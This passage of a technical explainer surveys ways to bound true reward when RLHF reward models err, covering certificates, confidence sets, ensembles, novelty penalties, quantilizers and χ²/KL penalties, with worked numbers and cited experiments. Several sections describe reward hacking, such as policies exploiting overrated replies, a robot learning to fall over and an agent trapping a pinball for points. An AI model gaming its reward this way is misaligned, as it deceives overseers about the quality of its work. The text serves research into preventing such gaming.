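A *uniform bound* holds for all candidates at once, so it also holds for whichever one is selected. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 bounds fails, one can allow each a failure probability of 0.005%, a thousandth of 5%. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin rises from 1.64 to 3.89 standard errors. In the example, the winner's bound now averages 0.44, below the true reward of 0.5.

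The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a million of them require a margin of 5.33 standard errors. But reinforcement learning could produce almost any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token replies, and covering them all requires about 46 standard errors. That figure assumes the reward model's errors are normally distributed, which nobody can check that far out.

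Standard errors also measure only chance variation. If a reward model overrates every confident-sounding answer by 0.3, and its standard error is 0.01, then subtracting 3.89 standard errors removes only about 0.04 of the 0.3.

### A certificate for medical outcomes

PROWL, Ishikawa and Tamano's method for choosing treatments, makes separate deductions for an over-optimistic reward and for chance. Each patient's record contains their characteristics, which of two treatments they received, and a recorded reward between 0 and 1. The allowance U, here called a *one-sided certificate*, can depend on all three. The *certified reward* is what remains of the recorded reward after deducting U.

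The data include each patient's outcome under only one treatment. To evaluate a treatment rule, the method uses the patients who received the treatment it recommends, and divides each one's certified reward by the probability of receiving that treatment. In a trial that assigns treatments by coin toss, this doubles these patients' certified rewards, and the other patients contribute zero. The expected average over all patients is the rule's *certified value*, which can't exceed its true value.

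An estimate from a limited number of patients may still be too high, especially for a rule that someone chose because of its high estimate. PROWL handles this with a *PAC-Bayes bound*, which applies to a probability distribution over rules. The analyst fixes a starting distribution Q₀ before seeing the data, then chooses a distribution Q afterwards and follows a rule drawn at random from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

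J(Q, R) ≥ V̂(Q) − K · [(KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + log(1/δ)) / (ηn) + η/8]

J(Q, R) is the true value of following a rule drawn from Q, V̂(Q) is its estimated certified value, and n is the number of patients. The rest of the formula is the deduction for chance:

- KL(Q ‖ Q₀) is the cost of choosing after seeing the data. It is zero if Q equals Q₀. If Q₀ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 rules and Q puts all of it on one, the cost is log 1,000, or 6.9.
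- log(1/δ) is the cost of confidence, which is 3.0 for 95%. Added to 6.9, it gives log(1,000/0.05), so this bound also divides a 5% failure probability among 1,000 candidates.
- η is a positive number that the analyst fixes in advance. A larger η shrinks the first fraction and raises the second.
- K is 2/ε − 1, where ε is the smallest probability that any patient had of receiving either treatment. A coin toss gives K = 3. If some patients had only a 1% chance of one treatment, K is 199, because a few patients then carry enormous weights.

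With 1,000 patients, a coin toss, η = 0.28 and the costs above, the deduction is 0.21, so an estimated certified value of 0.8 guarantees a true value of at least 0.59. With 100,000 patients and η = 0.028, the deduction falls to 0.02. But adding patients doesn't reduce U, because U covers a fault in the recorded reward itself.

The main theory assumes that the analyst already has a valid U, but Ishikawa and Tamano also let analysts learn U from a separate calibration sample. If the learned U is valid with probability 95% and the bound above holds with probability 95%, the final guarantee holds with probability at least 90.25%. A valid U must still cover essentially every future patient, so covering 95% of them isn't enough. Analysts would also need information about the true reward in the calibration sample. They can't calibrate U on the patients used to learn the treatment rule, because tuning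 U to tighten the bound on the same data would overfit a second time.

The simulator supplied a U that was valid by construction, so the results show how much a correct certificate helps but not how to find one. When both treatments had the same certificate, PROWL did about as well as the best standard methods. In a harder scenario, the recorded reward overstated one treatment's benefit, and the overstatement was largest for vulnerable patients. PROWL had the lowest or nearly the lowest regret in this scenario at every sample size from 100 to 2,000. As the overstatement grew, the version of PROWL without a certificate deteriorated more than any other method.

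Ishikawa and Tamano also used data from a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care or to an electronic alert about acute kidney injury. Their recorded reward gives 0.60 for surviving 14 days, 0.25 for avoiding dialysis and 0.15 for avoiding a worsening of the injury. People may disagree about these weights, so the paper lets them vary by up to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and uses the lowest total as the certified reward. A patient who survives without dialysis but whose injury worsens gets a recorded reward of 0.85 and a certified reward of 0.80. This U is a minimum over a known set of candidate rewards, so it is valid if the right weights are in the set. It doesn't cover anything the three outcomes leave out, such as harm after the first 14 days.

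| Rule | Recorded value | Certified value | Free of all three bad outcomes | Patients alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.918 | 0.905 | 79.7% | 0% |
| PROWL | 0.917 | 0.904 | 79.5% | 50% |
| PROWL without a certificate | 0.917 | 0.904 | 79.4% | 51% |
| Always alert | 0.914 | 0.900 | 78.3% | 100% |

Never alerting did best. PROWL was the best of the learned rules, but its lead over the version without a certificate is smaller than the standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002. The certified values in the table are estimates that leave out the deduction for chance, so they aren't guaranteed lower bounds. The PAC-Bayes bound also doesn't cover the tested rules, because it applies only to a rule drawn at random and these were fixed rules derived from Q.

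### Confidence sets from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which contain no recorded reward to correct. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends pessimism to this setting. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). For a language model, the features φ could be the inputs to its last layer.

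The method first finds the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most probable. It then forms a *confidence set* of all the weights close enough to θ̂ that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are among them. Each policy's pessimistic value is the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set give it, and the method picks the policy for which this value is highest. The minimum has an exact formula:

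Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖

Here φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, v is a reference vector, f is the radius of the confidence set, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared replies differed in each feature. The first term is the policy's estimated gain over the reference vector, and the second is the width.

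The width is large for policies that differ from the reference in ways the comparisons rarely tested. Suppose the compared replies typically differed by 1 in specificity and by 0.1 in slang. The width is then ten times as large for a policy one unit from the reference in slang as for a policy one unit away in specificity. The reference vector is necessary because comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the result is a lower bound on the gain over the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

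This bound is uniform without any counting of replies. If the true weights are in the set, the pessimistic value is valid for every policy at once. The radius depends on the number of features d and the number of comparisons n:

f = C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

where B limits the size of the weights. With a negligible λ, four times as many comparisons halve the width. The factor 1/γ depends on the largest reward that the assumptions allow. It is about 9.5 if rewards can reach 2 in either direction, and about 150 if they can reach 5. When one reply is far better than another, nearly every rater picks it, and the choices reveal little about how much better it is. The constant C is unspecified, so the theorem gives the rate at which the width shrinks but no number that a developer could certify.

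Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic method's regret depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's replies. In their four-action example, choosing by θ̂ alone loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic method's loss there shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because the method discounts actions that are rare in the data.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. With enough comparisons, the confidence set shrinks almost to a point even if no weighted sum matches the true reward, so a narrow set isn't evidence that the reward model is right. The theory also doesn't cover large neural networks, for which Zhu and colleagues point to approximations such as conservative Q-learning, or to penalties for moving away from a reference policy.

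### Bounding the average without bounding every action

Kumar and colleagues introduced *conservative Q-learning* in 2020 for systems that learn a task from a fixed set of recorded actions. A *Q-value* is the expected total reward after a given action in a given state. The method fits Q-values to the data, with an extra term that lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of actions that are common in the data. In a one-step task with plentiful data, the fitted value of action a is

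Q̂(a) = r(a) − α · [π(a)/π_data(a) − 1]

where r is the recorded reward, π is the new policy, π_data is the policy that produced the data, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the old policy took action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, the new policy reverses these shares, and α is 0.1. The method then overstates A's value by 0.075 and understates B's by 0.3. Under the new policy, the average error is 0.2 × 0.075 − 0.8 × 0.3, an understatement of 0.225. The average is never an overstatement because it equals −α times the sum of (π − π_data)²/π_data over the actions, where π and π_data are the new and old policies' probabilities of taking each action.

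This is a lower bound on one policy's value even though some individual Q-values are too high. The method can be less pessimistic because it doesn't have to understate the value of the well-tested action A. But the bound applies only to the policy used in the formula. For a policy that always takes A, the same Q-values would overstate the value by 0.075, so the algorithm has to refit them as the policy changes. And since r is the recorded reward, the method gives a lower bound on the true expected value only if r doesn't overstate the true reward on average.

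### Ensembles

For large reward models, developers often estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models with different random starting values or training data. If the models disagree about a reply, at least one must be wrong, so developers can use the amount of disagreement as the uncertainty width.

Suppose five reward models make independent errors, and each is equally likely to score a reply too high or too low. The lowest of the five scores is too high only if all five are, which happens 1 time in 32. With ten models, it happens 1 time in 1,024.

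Shared errors undermine this advantage. Suppose a common bias, such as a preference for long answers, makes every model's score too high on 20% of replies, and errors are independent on the rest. The minimum of five scores then overstates the true reward for 22.5% of replies. Using a hundred models would only lower this to 20%, and a policy that learns to write long answers could raise the share of overstated replies to nearly 100%.

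Coste and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They used synthetic labels and concluded that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from human annotators and reached a more qualified conclusion.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. On one summarisation task, the 25 largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining with the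 one that chose a response rated that response higher than the others did, so their errors were partly the same. An ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models did better than an ensemble of five that shared pretraining, and both did better than a single reward model.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries became too short when policies were trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when they were trained for quality. All the ensemble's members made similar errors about these outputs, so there was little disagreement to subtract.

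Overall, the minimum worked worse than the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. This doesn't make it a worse lower bound, since it is never above the average or the median.

Taking a minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which training on comparisons leaves arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero. This makes the models comparable with one another, but zero still doesn't correspond to a fixed level of true reward, because the scores sum to about zero whether both replies are terrible or both are excellent.

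Later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which the models share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added parameters called *low-rank adapters*. It reports a comparison in which the adapters worked better against reward hacking than the separate output layers did. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which leaves no disagreement to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that errors were most alike among models that share their original network.

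### One formula for several rules

The rules that Coste and colleagues tested are special cases or approximations of a formula that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, published in June 2026. They treat a reply's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that expresses the reward model's beliefs. An ensemble gives such a distribution if each member's score counts as equally probable. The pessimistic reward is then

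R̃(x, y) = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

In the derivation, an adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from p. A smaller β lets the adversary move further from p for the same penalty, so R̃ approaches the lowest reward possible under p as β shrinks and the average reward under p as β grows.

The formula can't exceed the average belief. The function exp(−r/β) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average reward:

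E_p[exp(−r/β)] ≥ exp(−E_p[r]/β)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −β reverses the inequality and gives R̃ ≤ E_p[r].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the average minus a multiple of the variance. For other distributions this is an approximation. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 0.9 and the other two give it 0.1, so the average is 0.74:

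| β | Exact formula | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.689 |
| 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.228 |
| 0.05 | 0.180 | −0.284 |

With β = 0.05, the approximation falls below 0.1, the lowest score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles because, in their analysis, the exact formula tends to come out too high when computed from a few sampled scores, which could make it fail as a lower bound. But the approximation is also rough, because a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%.

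Neither column has to lie below the true reward. If all ten models give a worthless reply 0.9, the formula returns 0.9 for every β. The formula would give a lower bound if the beliefs were calibrated on the policy's own outputs, so that replies with an average belief of 0.7 were worth 0.7 on average, but then the plain average would already be a lower bound. Any extra pessimism is a margin for miscalibration, and the formula doesn't determine how large that margin should be. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is convenient but unrelated to the size of the reward model's errors. They also warn that ordinary reward-model training harms calibration, because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

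### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Developers can also estimate uncertainty with a single reward model if they can detect replies unlike those it scores reliably. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. The predictor's error should be larger on unfamiliar kinds of reply. The method, called *caution*, subtracts λ times the squared error from each candidate's reward score and returns the candidate with the highest result. This reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards prediction error to encourage exploration.

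The accompanying theorem treats each reply as a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum that depends on only a few directions in this space. The learned reward matches it in those directions but adds a spurious weighted sum of the others. Let D be how far a reply extends in the spurious directions and b the size of the spurious weights. The overstatement is then at most b · D. If the predictor's error is at least (1 − c)D − ε, where c and ε describe its inaccuracy, and λ is at least b/(1 − c), the penalty covers the overstatement up to λε:

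r − λ · error ≤ R + λε

Subtracting a further λε would therefore give a true pointwise lower bound. Yu and colleagues show that the method's regret then stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, whereas the regret of ordinary best-of-N keeps growing.

Developers can't set λ this way because they don't know the size of the spurious weights. The theorem also uses the predictor's error, while the experiments use its square, which makes the penalty too small when the error is small. The model also doesn't reproduce the damage that best-of-N does in practice. If the spurious part varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-N gets 71% of the best achievable reward at every N, so its true reward keeps rising as N grows.

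In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The predictor learned only from answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Yu and colleagues then tested it on new GSM8K questions, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

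| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large N, though accuracy with both scores still fell by 1.5 points on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This result doesn't establish that the penalty matched the size of the reward model's errors.

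Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts specified a format for the final answer, and the reward model often gave high scores to long answers that didn't follow it. In one example, a wrong answer of this kind fell from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers even on easy problems.

Their other tests confirm that the penalty is a rough signal. Selecting answers with a predictor trained to reproduce a random network's outputs gave 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for one trained to reproduce the reward model's features. More elaborate predictors reproduced those features more accurately but led to worse selections, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. If U measured reward error, a better predictor should have improved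 it.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) applies a similar idea during reinforcement learning. Its reward model compresses each reply into features that help predict preferences, and training penalises replies whose features are far from those typical before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model were outliers. GPT-4 labelled the exploits, so the finding covers only those it could detect. The paper proves that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the feature space, but such an objective gives a lower bound on the true reward only if it subtracts at least as much as the reward model's actual error.

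Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. If a reward model overrates a common kind of wrong answer, the predictor will have seen many examples of it, and the penalty will be small. Yu and colleagues also rescale the reward scores and the penalties to have mean zero and standard deviation one. In one of their examples, a correct answer gets a combined score of 1.72, although no answer can be worth more than 1. The combined score can rank candidates, but it would have to be tied to the true reward's scale before it could give a lower bound.

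## Bounds for policies that stay close to a known one

An uncertainty penalty lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model may have overrated. Developers can also leave the scores unchanged and limit how far the new policy moves from the reference policy. If the proxy rarely overstates the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, a policy that behaves similarly can't gain much from overstatement.

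In the simplest version, π makes no output more than k times as likely as the reference policy π₀ does:

π(y | x) ≤ k · π₀(y | x) for every x and y

The excess is never negative, so multiplying each output's probability by at most k multiplies the average excess by at most k. Therefore

J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̂) − k · E_π₀[excess]

If the average excess under the reference policy is 0.01 and k is 10, the deduction is 0.1, so an average proxy score of 0.8 guarantees a true value of at least 0.7. The developers don't need to know which outputs the proxy overrates. Even if a single reply accounts for all the excess and the optimiser finds it, the new policy can produce that reply at most ten times as often as the reference policy does.

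### Quantilizers and best-of-N

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the research institute MIRI proposed the *q-quantilizer*, a policy with this limit built in. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely and all others become impossible, so k = 1/q. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference policy, and as q shrinks it approaches a policy that always picks the highest-scoring output. MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the guarantee in terms of costs that the proxy leaves out. A 0.1-quantilizer incurs at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

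For best-of-N, k = N, because best-of-N can return a reply only if that reply appears among the N draws. The probability of this is at most N times the reply's original probability.

In the earlier example with three replies, the proxy score is too high only for the rare one, and the average excess under the original model is 0.012. Best-of-4 has an average proxy score of 0.890, and subtracting 4 × 0.012 gives a lower bound of 0.842, just below the true value of 0.844. Best-of-100 has an average proxy score of 0.987, but subtracting 100 × 0.012 gives a lower bound of −0.213. The lower bound and the true quality both peak at N = 4, so a developer who knew only the proxy scores and the average excess under the original model could have picked the best N.

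Among all policies with the same k, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score, because it raises the probability of the top-ranked outputs as much as k allows. If the proxy score is an output's percentile, from 0 to 1, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95 and best-of-10 averages 0.91, with the same deduction for both. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other policy can guarantee a higher average true reward if developers know only that the proxy never understates the true reward and how much it overstates it on average under the reference policy. In the worst case, all the overstatement is on an output whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor.

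For the same reason, a penalty for unusual behaviour may not give any lower bound on the true reward. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent may subtract such a penalty from each action's score and then always take the action with the highest total. If the reference policy takes that action one time in a million, k is a million.

The average in this bound must be the average excess. Suppose the developers know only that the proxy's net error under the reference policy averages 0.01. Understatements elsewhere could be offsetting larger overstatements. If the proxy never understates the true reward by more than c, Carey's extension of the theorem adds c(1 − q)/q to the deduction. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the deduction rises from 0.1 to 0.55. If the understatement has no limit, only a policy that exactly imitates the reference policy has a guaranteed minimum true reward.

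Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to fall over. In another, a video pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the top-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two. One of these was pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions, although the theorem is about exact quantilizers and the networks only approximated them.

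In a task with many steps, k has to limit how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Limiting each choice separately isn't enough. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each of ten steps can make one sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. Similarly, if reinforcement learning raises the probability of each token in a 100-token reply by 10%, the whole reply becomes about 14,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps under an assumption about how costs in different rounds are related.

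### Correlation and the χ² divergence

The factor k depends on the single output whose probability has grown most, even if the policy rarely produces it. Laidlaw and colleagues use an average instead. Their theorem needs two quantities. The first is the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = E_μ₀[(R̂ − J(π₀, R̂)) · (R − J(π₀, R))] / (σ_R̂ · σ_R)

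Here μ₀ is the reference policy's occupancy measure, and σ_R̂ and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. The other quantity is the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) between the new policy's occupancy measure μ and the reference policy's:

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀ = E_μ[μ/μ₀] − 1

The χ² divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically. For a q-quantilizer of single replies, it is 1/q − 1, which is 1 for q = 0.5 and 9 for q = 0.1.

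Suppose r is positive and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. Then

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R̂) − J(π₀, R̂)] / σ_R̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The left side is the gain in true value and the first term on the right is the gain in proxy value, both in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.44, the penalty is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35. If χ² is 4, the penalty is 1.2, and the theorem guarantees only that any loss is at most 0.25.

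To prove the theorem, let Z and Ẑ be the true reward and the proxy, each rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. Under that policy, the difference Ẑ − rZ has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under π is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). This mean equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and solving for the true gain gives the theorem.

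This is a guarantee about improvement over the reference policy, and it becomes a lower bound on the true reward if the developers know the reference policy's true value and σ_R. The proxy's arbitrary zero and unit don't matter, because neither affects the correlation. The next table applies both methods to best-of-N in the three-reply example, where r is 0.85.

| N | Average proxy score | Floor from k = N | Floor from the correlation | True average |
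|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.842 | 0.818 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.932 | 0.704 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.987 | −0.213 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

At large N, the correlation gives the better lower bound because its penalty grows no faster than the square root of N, while the other penalty grows in proportion to N. The theorem is often much looser than here. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal with r = 0.8, selecting the top tenth of replies by proxy score would raise the true reward by 1.4 standard deviations. But the proxy gain would be 1.75 and the penalty 1.8, so the theorem would guarantee no gain. For the top third, it would guarantee a gain of 0.3.

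### Experiments in five environments

The theorem is a reason to maximise the proxy value minus λ · √χ², where λ = σ_R̂ · √(1 − r²), so a less accurate proxy needs a stronger penalty. Nobody can compute χ² directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ from that network's output.

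They compared this penalty with several others, including the usual KL penalty on action probabilities. The environments were the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets the level of lockdown, a simulator of diabetes patients who need insulin, a chatbot, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a small one was the proxy. The table gives median true rewards (higher is better), in thousands for the traffic and glucose simulators.

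| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

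Policies trained with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy in every setting tested. In the glucose simulator, where the proxy puts most weight on saving money on insulin, the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement, while the KL penalty on actions achieved none. For the chatbot, the two penalties had similar median results, but the KL penalty was less reliable. Across five training runs, an AI judge preferred the χ² policy's replies to the reference policy's 52% to 54% of the time. It preferred the KL policy's replies 12% to 54% of the time, a wider range because one run ended in reward hacking.

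These results use the best strength for each type of penalty, which was found using the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to estimate r and might choose a poor strength. The training method also discards the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end when it estimates χ², to keep training stable. That is reasonable for training, but a certificate needs to include those ratios because the largest ones can account for most of χ².

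### When the bound can't show an improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but the theorem can't guarantee a true improvement for any policy. Their example for r = 0.5 can be applied to the clinic, with rewards from −1 to 1. Two thirds of the prompts concern dosage. The reference policy answers half of these well (true reward 1, proxy 1) and half badly (true reward −1, proxy 0). The remaining prompts concern diet and have only one possible reply (true reward 0, proxy −1). Always giving the good dosage reply raises the true average by 0.67 and the proxy average by 0.33, but the theorem guarantees only that the true average won't fall by more than 0.49. A smaller change in the same direction shrinks the proxy gain and the penalty in proportion, so the theorem still can't guarantee an improvement.

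The correlation is low here because the two rewards differ on diet prompts, where the policy has no choice to make. In single-reply tasks, developers can remove such differences by subtracting from each reward its average for that prompt under the reference policy. Every policy faces the same prompts, so this changes no policy's gain. In the example, the subtraction raises r to 1, and the theorem then guarantees the full 0.67. It also removes the arbitrary offset c(x) that comparisons leave in a reward model. This doesn't work for tasks with many steps, because the policy influences which states it reaches.

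Long tasks also explain why limiting changes in action probabilities isn't enough. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which the system can leave a good state for a permanently bad one, and the proxy gives the bad state a higher reward. The two rewards still correlate because they agree on other states, which the system can't influence. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step. Doubling this to 2% gives a KL divergence of only 0.004 in that state, but cuts the discounted time spent there by a third. With a discount factor of 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence is ten times smaller and the loss is still a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average *f-divergence* between action probabilities, a family that includes KL and χ², can guarantee an improvement in every task, however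 one scales it.

The glucose simulator shows the same effect. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range.

For a language model that writes a single reply, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

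### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty has another weakness, even for single replies. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

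Such a policy can be constructed by raising the total probability of replies whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold t to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average proxy reward. Suppose the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³. For t = 1,000, the policy raises that probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average proxy reward rises by about 1.5, and the KL divergence is 0.013. For t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same, but the divergence is only 0.00003. If the extreme scores are errors, true value hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for cases where the proxy reward is enormous but the system is no better than before optimisation.

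The χ² divergence doesn't have this weakness when the errors have finite variance. In the same example, it is about 1,000 at the lower threshold and about a million at the higher one.

With light tails, a small KL divergence does limit the error. If the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the same construction has a KL divergence of about 1 for any large t. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average error rises by at most σ · √(2 · KL). If σ is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 2, the deduction is 0.2 plus the average error under the reference policy.

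If the true reward is bounded, a small KL divergence also limits how much the true value can change, regardless of the proxy. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the true value can't change by more than √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits any loss to 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which is the largest loss possible on this scale, so the bound is no longer informative.

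Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In their example, which meets that condition, true rewards are normally distributed and the proxy is exact except for outputs worth between −1 and 1, where it is noisy. Almost all the highest proxy scores belong to these mediocre outputs.

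They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for high-scoring text but found nothing extreme enough to exploit. Using the best result 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 13. They infer that the models' errors are probably light-tailed too. But reward hacking is common with such models, and they attribute this to errors that depend on the true reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the reward models are now old.

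Developers can cap proxy rewards so that they don't grow without limit. If the true reward can't exceed 1, any proxy score above 1 is too high, and lowering it to 1 only reduces the error. Kwa and colleagues warn against capping when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad.

### Choosing replies under a χ² penalty

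Some recent alternatives to best-of-N use a χ² penalty. Huang and colleagues' cautious algorithm from 2025 and the constrained pessimistic sampling that Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2026 both aim to maximise, for each prompt,

E_π[R̂] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π₀)

(Wachi and colleagues first restrict the choice to replies that pass the safety filter.) Under the χ² penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's probability by (R̂ − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If one reply scores 1 higher than another, its multiplier is therefore 1/β higher, whereas under a KL penalty of the same strength it would be exp(1/β) times as large. With β = 0.1, that means 10 higher under the χ² penalty and about 22,000 times as large under the KL penalty.

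In the three-reply example with β = 0.1, the method multiplies the probability of the best reply by 1.9 and that of the rare, overrated reply by 2.9, and it drops the third. The true value is 0.871, while best-of-N reaches at most 0.844. The lower bound from k = 2.9 is also 0.871, because the only overrated reply has the largest multiplier. Drawing more replies approximates this policy more closely but doesn't make the search more extreme. A poor choice of β can still reduce the true value, which falls to 0.784 with β = 0.01, where the rare reply's multiplier is 11.6.

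### Stopping before the true reward falls

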